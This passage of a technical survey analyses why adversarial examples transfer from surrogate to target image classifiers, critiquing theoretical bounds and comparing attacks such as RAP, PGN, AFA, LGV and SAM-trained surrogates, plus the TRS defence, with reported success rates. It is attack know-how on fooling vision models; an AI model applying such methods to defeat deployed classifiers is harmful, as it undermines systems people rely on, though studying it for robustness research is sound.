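$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_u\|\nabla\ell(f(x+\delta+u),y)\|,$$

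where $u$ is uniform random noise. It penalises the average slope in a neighbourhood and approximates the necessary second derivatives by comparing gradients at nearby points. If the slope is zero throughout the neighbourhood, the curvature is zero as well, but a merely small slope does not ensure small curvature. A ripple of $0.0001\sin(1000x)$ has a slope of at most 0.1 and a curvature of up to 100. Such a ripple barely changes the loss, so ignoring it may be sensible, but the penalty then no longer controls the bound.

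Fan and colleagues report an average success rate of 90% against transformers. In Zheng and colleagues' untargeted tests, which used other surrogates and a limit of 4/255, TPA averaged 28.2% over all targets, below PGN (34.5%) and even MI-FGSM (30.1%).

### Deceptive flatness

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to measure flatness in input space. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in the loss within a neighbourhood of radius $\xi$, which RAP tries to reduce. First-order flatness is $\xi$ times the steepest gradient anywhere in that neighbourhood, and they place PGN in this category. They argue that a gradient-based search can settle in a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness. To address this, they propose a weighted average of both measures.

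By definition, however, first-order flatness is stricter than zeroth-order flatness if the neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball, because the loss cannot drop by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope on the way. Suppose the loss stays at 8 up to 0.5 units from the example and then falls steadily to 1 at 0.6 units. With a radius of 0.4, both measures are zero. With a radius of 1, the zeroth-order measure is 7 and the first-order measure is 70. An attacker will misjudge the flatness if the radius is too small or the search misses the slope, and averaging the two measures fixes neither problem.

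Their bound borrows a discrepancy term from domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that must work on data from new sources. The target's average risk over the neighbourhood is at most the surrogate's risk at the example, plus the combined flatness measure, plus the largest difference between the two models' losses in the neighbourhood. Zeroth-order flatness alone would give a tighter bound, so the theorem doesn't justify adding the first-order measure. The bound includes flatness only because it covers the average risk over a neighbourhood. At the example itself, the target's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the difference between their losses there, whether or not the region is flat.

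The resulting attack, AFA, departs even further from the theory. It samples 20 random points around the current image and computes gradients at each point and at three points shifted from it. The combination of gradients derived from the objective began to point the wrong way after about seven steps, so Zhang and colleagues added the gradients at the three shifted points directly. With their settings, the flatness terms have a coefficient of about 0.003, so each of the four gradients has a weight between 0.998 and 1.002. The attack in effect averages gradients over a wide neighbourhood.

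With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AFA fooled six other standard convolutional networks 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 87.0% for PGN and 79.0% for RAP. Against a vision transformer, AFA succeeded 56.7% of the time, PGN 50.7% and RAP 23.7%. AFA computes about twice as many gradients as PGN and chooses its sample points differently, so its lead is not clear evidence that combining two kinds of flatness helps.

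### What an attacker can compute

All three bounds contain terms that an attacker can estimate from surrogates and at least one that depends on the target.

| Bound | From the surrogates | Unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Worst risk near the example, penalty for the number of surrogates | Discrepancy between the surrogate and target distributions |
| Fan and colleagues | Slope and curvature of the loss | Difference between the models on clean images, constants of the image distribution |
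| Zhang and colleagues | Risk at the example, both flatness measures | Largest difference between the models' losses near the example |

The attacks optimise only the part of each bound that the attacker can estimate. Optimising that part would be worth trying without a theorem, and RAP and PGN had already shown that it could work. The bounds are more useful as a reminder that even a perfectly flat example can fail to transfer if the target differs too much from the surrogates.

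An attacker can roughly estimate this risk by leaving out one kind of surrogate and treating models of that kind as targets. Zheng and colleagues did this with DRAP. Removing all standard convolutional surrogates lowered its success rate against standard convolutional targets from 80.3% to 47.8%. Removing all standard transformers lowered its success rate against such transformers from 42.6% to 35.2%. Removing only half the surrogates of one kind made little difference, so having some models of each kind mattered more than having many. The 32.5-point drop for convolutional networks is far larger than the 2.5 points that the flatness term added on average. An attacker cannot use this test to learn how an attack will do on a kind of model they don't have.

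## How well the surrogate itself generalises

An attacker can search for flat regions of a fixed surrogate's loss, but one who trains their own surrogate can also choose how to train it. Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate has a smaller generalisation gap, in the ordinary sense of the difference between its performance on training images and on new images.

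### The adversarial example game

Their theory uses a game from *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). The attacker moves first and commits to an attack scheme $\delta$, a rule that assigns a perturbation to every image and label. A defender who knows the scheme then picks the classifier that copes with it best from a class $\mathcal F$. The attacker therefore solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\,[\ell(f(X+\delta(X,Y)),Y)].$$

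The defender picks the classifier in the class with the lowest loss, so the attacker is guaranteed at least the value of the game against any target in the class. This guarantee is pessimistic because a real company usually trains its model before seeing the attack.

Adversarial training reverses the order, with the classifier chosen before the attack, and this can change the outcome. Suppose the class contains only A and B, and the attacker has two perturbations, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. If the attacker commits to one perturbation first, the defender picks the classifier it doesn't fool, but if the defender commits first, the attack always works. If both can randomise, the attack works half the time in either order. Bose and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference when the loss is convex, the attacker can use any rule within the limit, including random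 ones, and the class contains the average of any two of its classifiers. Networks with a fixed architecture do not meet the last condition.

Bose and colleagues train one network to generate perturbations while a classifier learns to resist them. With a ResNet-18 as the classifier, their CIFAR-10 perturbations gave unseen VGG-16 networks an error rate of 93.8%, compared with 77.4% for input diversity and 63.9% for MI-FGSM. They describe scaling the method to ImageNet as a major challenge.

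### The generalisation error of an attack scheme

Wang and Farnia measure an attack scheme's transferability by its loss after the defender's best reply. They compare this loss on all images with the loss on $n$ training images:

$$T(\delta)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E\,[\ell(f(X+\delta(X,Y)),Y)],\qquad \hat T(\delta)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i+\delta(x_i,y_i)),y_i).$$

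The generalisation error of the scheme is $\hat T(\delta)-T(\delta)$. If the scheme is fixed in advance, this error is zero or negative on average, because the defender can fit a classifier to the particular $n$ attacked images. The error can be positive on average only if the scheme depends on those images, as it does when the attacker trains a surrogate on them.

To link schemes to surrogates, Wang and Farnia replace the hard perturbation limit with a penalty. For a surrogate $h$, the attacker maximises

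$$\mathbb E\,[\ell(h(X+\delta(X,Y)),Y)]-\frac\lambda2\,\mathbb E\,\|\delta(X,Y)\|_2^2.$$

If the penalty outweighs the curvature of the surrogate's loss, there is a single best perturbation for each image. At that point the two slopes balance, so

$$\delta^*=\frac1\lambda\nabla_x\ell(h(x+\delta^*),y).$$

For example, suppose the loss is $x^2/2$ and the input is the single number $x=1$. With $\lambda=4$, the best perturbation is 1/3, since the slope of the loss at 4/3 is 4/3 and a quarter of that is 1/3. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss grows faster than the penalty, so there is no best perturbation. Each sufficiently smooth surrogate thus has exactly one optimal attack, and that attack determines the slope of the surrogate's loss at every input. A bound on a class of smooth networks can then become a bound on a class of attacks.

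### The bound, term by term

For the optimal attack $\delta_w$ on a surrogate with weights $w$, the theorem is that with probability at least $1-\omega$

$$\hat T(\delta_w)-T(\delta_w)\le O\!\left(c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\omega)}{n}}+\frac{(B+L_w/\lambda)\,(R_V+L_wR_w/\tau^2)\,\ln n\,\ln D}{n}\right).$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $c$ | The largest possible loss |
| $B$ | The norm of all $n$ training images together |
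| $L_w$ | The product of the surrogate's spectral norms, which limits how fast its output can change |
| $L_w/\lambda$ | The greatest possible length of a perturbation |
| $R_w$, $R_V$ | The capacity of the surrogate, and of the largest network in the target class |
| $\tau$ | The margin by which the penalty outweighs the curvature |
| $D$ | The largest dimension of any weight matrix |

A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Smaller spectral norms reduce $L_w$ and $R_w$, so Wang and Farnia recommend capping them when training a surrogate.

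The bound is too loose to give numerical guarantees. $B$ grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, so the second term shrinks only as $\ln n/\sqrt n$. The printed $L_w/\lambda$ covers a single perturbation, but the proof needs the norm of all $n$ perturbations together, so it should also carry a factor of $\sqrt n$. For eight-layer target networks with a spectral norm of 1 in each layer and 25,000 images of norm 30, $R_V$ is at least 22.6 and the second term is at least 43 before constant factors. A bound this large is uninformative for a loss of at most 1. An attacker cannot reduce $R_V$ by changing the surrogate.

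The smoothness condition also restricts the theorem to very small perturbations. For an eight-layer surrogate whose layers have spectral norm 1, $\lambda$ must exceed 8, so no perturbation can be longer than 1/8. Wang and Farnia's experiments allow perturbations of 5% of the average image norm, which is 1.5 if that average is 30.

Even a tight version would bound only the difference between transfer on training images and transfer on new ones. A surrogate whose weights are all zero has $L_w=0$, so its part of the bound is zero, but its optimal attack leaves every image unchanged. A low generalisation error implies good transfer only if $\hat T$ is high, and a rich target class can make $\hat T$ low by fitting the attacked training images.

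### Spectral caps and early stopping

The experiments instead measure the gap between the surrogate's accuracy on training images and on test images. Wang and Farnia trained the surrogates, AlexNet and Inception networks, adversarially, so both accuracies are for attacked images. The targets are VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks with standard training. Surrogates and targets were trained on separate halves of the training data, and the transfer rate covers only images that the target labels correctly when clean.

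Wang and Farnia tried two ways to narrow the gap. One rescales any layer whose spectral norm exceeds a cap $\beta$. The other, early stopping, ends training when accuracy on held-out images is highest. The table gives results for PGD with a limit on the Euclidean norm.

| Dataset and surrogate | Method | Accuracy gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Spectral cap | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5% → 16.2% |
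| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Early stopping | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8% → 15.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Spectral cap | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4% → 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | Early stopping | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7% → 19.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers), Inception | Spectral cap | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3% → 33.9% |

Transfer improved every time, and ResNet-18 targets showed the same pattern. But the size of the gap is a poor predictor of transfer. With AlexNet, the gap was 6.1 points under early stopping and 34.2 under the spectral cap, yet the two surrogates transferred about equally well.

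The gap between training and test accuracy can also shrink because the surrogate does worse on the training images. When Wang and Farnia stopped training Inception early, its training accuracy fell from 97.0% to 59.1%, while its test accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. The fall in training accuracy accounts for about 38 of the 44 points by which the gap narrowed. A surrogate that guesses at random has no gap, but its gradients are useless to an attacker.

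The rise in test accuracy means the early-stopped surrogate was more robust on new images, which may help transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than standard ones on ImageNet. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear link between robustness and transfer among ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. However, ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link.

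### Smoothness or generalisation?

A spectral cap also makes the surrogate smoother, which might itself explain better transfer. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already linked local roughness of the loss surface to poor transfer. Wang and Farnia's full results for different caps help to compare the two explanations. The table covers two of their CIFAR-10 series, both with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel value.

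| Cap $\beta$ | AlexNet, FGSM: gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 | Inception, PGD: gap (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7 | 19.9% | 8.2 | 49.7% |
| 1.3 | 61.0 | 16.9% | 14.0 | 46.6% |
| 1.6 | 63.2 | 14.6% | 19.0 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 58.0 | 12.8% | 23.4 | 40.8% |
| 3 | 56.5 | 11.5% | 24.1 | 39.8% |
| None | 59.6 | 10.2% | 18.4 | 41.9% |

With AlexNet, each tightening of the cap improved transfer, even when the gap widened. A cap of 1.3 widened the gap slightly and lowered test accuracy, but raised transfer from 10.2% to 16.9%, which supports smoothness as the explanation. With Inception, better transfer went with a narrower gap instead. Caps of 2 and 3 widened the gap and made transfer worse than with no cap, which is hard to explain by smoothness alone.

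A cleaner test would narrow the gap by adding training images, without a cap and with the same number of training steps. It would also have to measure the surrogate's smoothness, since extra data might change that too.

### Surrogates that stop before their best accuracy

Miller and Vosoughi (2020) used partly trained surrogates before Wang and Farnia's paper. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, they saved a surrogate after each pass through the training data and made adversarial examples from the saved versions. They call a surrogate undertrained if it has had less training than the version with the lowest validation loss. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 cut a DenseNet-121's accuracy to 15.9%, while examples from an undertrained ResNet-18 cut it to 2.2%.

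Wang and Farnia stopped training when held-out accuracy was highest, but Miller and Vosoughi found the best surrogates before validation loss reached its minimum. This is evidence against generalisation as the cause, because an undertrained surrogate has a higher loss on new images by definition. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the effect to lower curvature of the loss in input space and to gradients that resemble those of other models. Both quantities predicted transfer in a regression, but this does not establish that they cause it. MobileNetV2, whose curvature did not dip midway through training, gained little from undertraining.

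Miller and Vosoughi also found no such effect when both the surrogate and the target were robustly trained. Wang and Farnia, who did find gains from early stopping, attacked standard targets, which may explain the apparent conflict.

### Robust features first?

Several researchers proposed another explanation of early stopping, which is that networks first learn mostly robust features, which still predict the label after a small attack on the image, and learn non-robust ones later. Stopping early would then leave a surrogate that relies on features other models share.

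In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested this with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. If the explanation were right, a surrogate that learns from non-robust features should transfer better the longer it trains. Instead, over 150 epochs, transfer from both kinds of surrogate peaked around epoch 50 and again around epoch 100, and declined after each peak. They also trained a surrogate on ordinary CIFAR-10 and attacked one target trained on robust features and three trained on non-robust ones, and found that the same epoch was best against all four.

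Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features. In their replication, standard training on this dataset gave only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This weakens the half of the test that used robust features, but the older account still doesn't explain the decline for surrogates trained on non-robust features.

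### Sharpness in weight space

Gubri and colleagues study the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Their standard schedule divides it by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and transfer to each of ten targets was highest between epochs 51 and 55. When they cut the rate only once, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, transfer peaked after the cut each time, but it did not peak when the rate stayed constant.

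They also measured sharpness using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvature in all directions. Both dropped abruptly at each cut in the learning rate, then rose slowly as transfer declined. In their account, training first bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss, descends once the steps are smaller, and later sinks into a narrow hole specific to one network. The timing fits this account, but each cut also changes the training loss and accuracy at the same moment.

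Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) offers a more direct test, because it tries to avoid sharp regions throughout training. Each step moves the weights $w$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the training loss $L$ fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}\right).$$

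The usual $\rho$ for good accuracy is 0.05, but Gubri and colleagues found that values of 0.3 to 0.4 were best for transfer. They chose $\rho$ and the stopping epoch using separate validation targets. The table gives average success rates against ten targets for I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate and perturbations limited to 4/255.

| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
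| Full training | 56.1% | 17.8% |
| Early stopping | 70.2% | 20.0% |
| Averaging the weights of late epochs | 60.3% | 20.8% |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | 85.5% | 48.8% |

The most accurate surrogate did not give the best transfer. With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, SAM with the usual $\rho$ had the highest accuracy, 70.3%. The large $\rho$ improved transfer but lowered accuracy to 67.9%, below that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate's test accuracy increased late in ordinary training while its transfer fell. Wang and Farnia could reply that their claim concerns the generalisation gap and not accuracy itself, since strong regularisation also makes the training images harder to fit.

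However, regularisation alone does not explain the improvement. When Gubri and colleagues varied weight decay, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates transferred best with the value used to train the targets, while the smaller ResNet-18 did best with less. Stronger weight decay than the targets' did not help, so an attacker cannot assume that every way of simplifying a surrogate improves transfer.

It is also uncertain whether SAM works by reducing sharpness. In one comparison in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), adding SAM to weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 23.5 to 16.4 points, but all three measures of sharpness more than doubled. The comparison did not test transfer, but it shows SAM can improve generalisation without finding a flatter minimum.

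Crawford and colleagues offer another reason why SAM might help. They distinguish attacks on features that many networks use from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. They separate the two by checking whether an adversarial example also changes the average prediction of four networks with the same architecture but different random seeds. SAM protected specifically against bugs. An attack on a SAM surrogate would therefore waste less of its perturbation on blind spots that other networks don't share. However, the four comparison networks were trained in the same way as the attacked one, so the experiment does not test transfer to targets trained without SAM.

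### LGV and the limits of a better surrogate

The LGV attack (Gubri et al., 2022) combines a better position in weight space with an ensemble. It continues training a trained network for a few epochs at a high learning rate and collects the weights along the way as surrogates. The reasoning resembles the plateau argument for images. If a target behaves like the surrogate with slightly shifted weights, an attack made in a flat region of weight space should still work on the target.

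On ImageNet at 4/255, LGV succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the original ResNet-50. A single network with LGV's averaged weights reached 38.7%, so more than half of the gain came without an ensemble. Starting LGV from a SAM surrogate raised the rate only to 54.7%, perhaps because the high learning rate moves the weights away from the region that SAM found.

Flatness in weight space and flatness in input space seem to help separately. RAP, which searches for a flat region around the image, raised success from 17.8% to 26.2% with the ordinary surrogate and from 48.8% to 56.2% with the SAM surrogate.

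Wang and colleagues conclude in their benchmark that better surrogate training reduces overfitting to a single architecture. In Gubri and colleagues' tests, the reduction was small where architectures differed most. Adversarial examples made on the ImageNet SAM surrogate fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 85.7% of the time but fooled the two vision transformers only 4.0% and 8.2% of the time, up from 1.8% and 3.3% with an ordinarily trained surrogate.

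## Bounds from the similarity of two models, and cases where transfer fails

Adversarial examples from Gubri and colleagues' SAM surrogate transferred far better to another ResNet-50 than to vision transformers. The surrogate was the same, so the difference must come from how it relates to each target. Several theories therefore compare one surrogate with one target. They need no probability distribution over models, but they depend on properties of the target that an attacker usually cannot measure.

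### The loss after one gradient step

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define an example's transferability as the loss it causes on the target $G$. They treat that loss as linear near the clean image, so a perturbation $\delta$ raises it by about $\delta\cdot g_G$, where $g_G$ is the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker does not know $g_G$ and moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient $g_F$ instead. The target's loss then rises by about

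$$\epsilon\,\frac{g_F\cdot g_G}{\|g_F\|}=\epsilon\,\|g_G\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target would gain $\epsilon\|g_G\|$, so the cosine is the share of that gain that survives the transfer. If the target's gradient has length 5 and $\epsilon=1.5$, a direct attack raises the loss by 7.5, and an attack through a surrogate with cosine 0.2 raises it by 1.5.

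Demontis and colleagues call this cosine gradient alignment. They tested it on classifiers that tell the digit 8 from the digit 9, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. For each pair, they divided the target's error rate under the transfer attack by its error rate under a direct attack. The correlation between this ratio and gradient alignment was 0.91 for the digit classifiers and 0.69 for classifiers that detect Android malware.

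Even a small cosine can matter in high dimensions. For a 299-by-299 colour image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A step along a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 would raise the loss about 26 times as much as random noise of the same length. Transfer is therefore still possible between networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular, as Liu and colleagues found for theirs.

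The formula does not apply to random forests, which combine many decision trees and whose outputs change in jumps rather than smoothly. In one tree, the decision between the digits 8 and 9 depended on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. With $\epsilon=1$, attacks that changed almost every pixel slightly gave the forests error rates of 43% to 54%. The malware forests were much more robust because the attacks on them changed only a few features and so did not affect most of the trees.

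### Complex targets and simple surrogates

Demontis and colleagues trained a complex version of each type of classifier, with weaker regularisation, and a simple version, with stronger regularisation. The table gives each version's error rate under direct attack with $\epsilon=1$, and the average error rate of other classifiers under attacks that used that version as the surrogate, with $\epsilon=2$. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to separate two classes by a wide margin.

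| Classifier | Direct attack: complex | Direct attack: simple | As surrogate: complex | As surrogate: simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| Non-linear SVM | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

Complexity makes a model easier to attack but less useful as a surrogate. Complex models tend to have larger gradients, which raises $\|g_G\|$ when they are targets. When they are surrogates, the attack direction depends on the particular training sample. Complex linear SVMs trained on separate samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for simple ones. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that linear classifiers learn similar weights from different subsets of the data, but this explanation holds only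 with enough regularisation.

Demontis and colleagues link the surrogate's complexity to the variance of its loss across training sets. This variance does not appear in the formula, and it can change without changing the attack. Their loss is $-yf(x)$, so dividing a surrogate's output by ten makes the variance 100 times smaller but leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. The cosine between two surrogates trained on separate samples avoids this problem, and an attacker can compute it without access to the target.

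### A lower bound from similar gradients

The linear formula is an approximation. *TRS* turns the same idea into a theorem by limiting how much each loss can curve. It assumes that moving an image by a distance $t$ changes the gradient of either model's loss by at most $\beta t$. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient at the clean image closely approximates the gradient at every point along the perturbation.

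Suppose an untargeted attack fails against the surrogate $F$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of images, and the two models mislabel shares $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ of clean images. Let $\underline S$ be the smallest cosine between their gradients over all images and labels. The probability that both models label the clean image correctly and the attacked image wrongly is at least

$$1-\alpha-\eta_F-\eta_G-\frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)\big(c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline S}\big)}{\epsilon-c_G}.$$

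The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ describe how far the attack must push an image along a model's gradient to change its label. For one image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, this distance is about

$$\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell(x',y')-\ell(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|}.$$

The minimum is the lowest loss for any wrong label. For the surrogate, $c_F$ is the smallest value over all images after subtracting $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ from the numerator. For the target, $c_G$ is the largest value after adding $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ to the numerator. More curvature lowers $c_F$ and raises $c_G$, and both changes weaken the bound.

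An attack that fools the surrogate pushes the image a distance of at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. Two unit vectors with a cosine of at least $\underline S$ are at most $\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$ apart, so the same perturbation pushes the image at least $c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$ along the target's gradient. If this lower bound exceeds $c_G$, the attack also fools the target.

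The published proof then applies Markov's inequality, which bounds a probability using an average, and this makes the guarantee much weaker. With $\epsilon=1$, $c_F=0.6$, $c_G=0.2$, $\alpha=0.05$, clean error rates of 2% and $\underline S=0.98$, the theorem guarantees a transfer rate of only 7%. But the push along the target's gradient is at least 0.4, twice what is needed to fool the target, so every attack that fools the surrogate also fools the target. This direct argument, which is not in *TRS*, guarantees 91%. It still guarantees 91% at $\underline S=0.95$, where the theorem's bound is negative.

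Both versions need $c_F-\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$ to exceed $c_G$, which is a very strong condition. Fooling the surrogate on its easiest image must take a larger perturbation than fooling the target on its hardest image. Two identical models don't meet this condition, although every successful attack on one works on the other. If $c_G$ is at least zero, the cosine must also exceed 0.5 for every image and label. The version for targeted attacks is weaker still, because its bound is never above zero.

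### An upper bound, and the role of smoothness

*TRS* also limits how often an attack can transfer:

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model gives to any wrong label on a clean image, $B$ is the maximum gradient length, and $\overline S$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound applies only when the denominator is positive.

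The square root arises because one perturbation cannot point fully along two different gradients. For at least one of the models, the perturbation's component along the gradient is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}$. This is $\epsilon$ for gradients that point the same way, about $0.71\epsilon$ for perpendicular ones and zero for opposite ones.

Perpendicular gradients therefore give limited protection, and shorter gradients can give more. For example, with $\epsilon=0.5$, $B=2$, $\beta=0.5$, $\ell_{\min}=3$ and average clean losses of 0.05, the bound is 11.4% for parallel gradients and 8.6% for perpendicular ones. Halving $B$ lowers it to 5.3% even if the gradients stay parallel.

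With these numbers, however, the surrogate is already robust. The same reasoning applied to the surrogate alone, with $B=2$, shows that the attack fools it on at most 5.7% of images. An attack cannot transfer more often than it fools the surrogate, so the transfer rate is also at most 5.7%, a tighter bound than the 8.6% from perpendicular gradients.

Curvature matters because the cosine between two models' loss gradients describes only one point. The gradients can be perpendicular at the clean image but more closely aligned a short distance away, so both losses can rise along the same path. Low curvature limits how far the gradients can turn within the allowed perturbation.

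### A defence built from the bounds

The defence in *TRS* trains several networks together and uses them as an ensemble. For each pair of networks, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(\nabla\ell_F,\nabla\ell_G)|+\lambda_b\max_{\hat x\text{ near }x}\big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|\big).$$

The first term pushes the networks' gradients towards being perpendicular. Without the absolute value, training would push them in opposite directions, which would make the networks' predictions conflict. For the second term, training finds the point near each training image where the gradients are largest and reduces them there.

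The table gives the ensemble's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack that has access to its gradients. DVERGE is an earlier defence that trains each network to resist attacks made on the others. The limits apply to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty, short gradients at training images only | 73.4% | 15.7% |
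| DVERGE | 69.2% | 37.1% |
| Full TRS penalty | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Perpendicular gradients alone gave no protection, as the theory suggests. The full penalty did best in this test. Against single-step FGSM on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.02$, however, it kept only 44.2% accuracy, while DVERGE kept 63.8%.

These results do not show how much of the protection comes from reduced transfer, because shorter gradients also make each network harder to attack on its own. The defence also helped against attacks made on separate surrogate ensembles. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=0.06$, the defended ensemble kept over 25% accuracy, while every other defence fell below 6%. The cosine penalty applies only between members of the defended ensemble, so the robustness of the individual networks is a likely reason for this gain.

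### Accurate models with different weaknesses

The low-risk lemma in *TRS* limits how often two accurate models can disagree on attacked inputs. It does not use gradients. If both models mislabel at most 2% of clean inputs and an attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most 0.10, the models disagree on at most $2\times0.02+0.10=14\%$ of attacked inputs.

But if such an attack preserves the true labels, it can fool the surrogate at most 12% of the time, so the permitted disagreement could account for every success. Stronger attacks have the same problem. Fooling a share $s$ of inputs on a model with error rate $r$ requires a shift $\rho$ of at least $s-r$, so the guaranteed success rate on the other model, $s-2r-\rho$, is at most $-r$.

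Two perfectly accurate models can fail to share adversarial examples. Suppose each image has two pixels, both equal to $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. One model uses the sign of the first pixel and the other uses the sign of the second. For an image with both pixels at $+1$, an attack on the first model changes only the first pixel and succeeds once it lowers that pixel by more than 1. The second model does not use the first pixel, so the attack never fools it, however large the change.

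Lowering both pixels equally fools both models once the perturbation is longer than $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), so a shared adversarial example exists if the limit is larger than that. An attacker with only the first model has no reason to try this direction, but an attacker who averages the outputs of both models moves in it from the first step.

The shared direction points from the average image of one class to the average image of the other. Moving an image in the direction from the positive average to the negative average lowers its score under every linear classifier that gives the positive class a higher average score than the negative class. The perturbation may still be too small to change the label. If the two classes have the same average image, this argument gives no shared direction.

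### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer well

Networks trained to resist very small perturbations often make better surrogates than standard networks, but training against larger perturbations can make them worse. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. They trained networks against increasingly large perturbations and compared the networks' gradients with those of standard targets. As the perturbations grew, the curvature of the loss fell steeply and then levelled off, but the average cosine between the gradients kept falling. The first small increases in robustness therefore make the surrogate much smoother while reducing gradient similarity only a little.

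Zhang and colleagues support this with a version of the lower bound from *TRS* that measures curvature only at natural images. This change is not valid in general, because a loss can have no curvature at a natural image but still curve between that image and the attacked one. The case for the trade-off therefore rests on their experiments.

The table gives PGD success rates at 8/255, averaged over four targets with standard training. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

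| Training of the surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 95.0% | 67.9% |
| Penalty on the gradients of the logits | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| SAM | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| SAM with the logit penalty | 98.4% | 77.3% |
| Strong label smoothing | 52.9% | 8.6% |
| Strong mixup | 33.5% | 9.9% |

Label smoothing, which trains a network on less certain labels, shows that smoothness alone does not ensure good transfer. It reduced curvature on both datasets, but it also made the surrogate's gradients much less like the target's, and transfer fell sharply. SAM gave less smooth losses in input space than the two gradient penalties, but it transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette. Combining SAM with the logit penalty gave better transfer than either alone on both datasets.

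In these tests, Mixup blends the surrogate's training images, whereas Admix blends images during the attack. Zhang and colleagues report that the augmentations that produced the best generalisation also produced the worst surrogates. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Farnia's view that better generalisation causes better transfer, unless that view assumes that other factors, such as gradient similarity, stay fixed.

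Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because, in adversarial training, the surrogate learns from images that differ from the target's training images. The training objective must matter too, because the two gradient penalties leave the training images unchanged but produce gradients that align especially well with those of adversarially trained networks.

If similarity to the target matters, robust surrogates should have their greatest advantage against robust targets. *Defense That Attacks* tested this on 2,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 16/255, using four surrogates and eight targets of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means better transfer.

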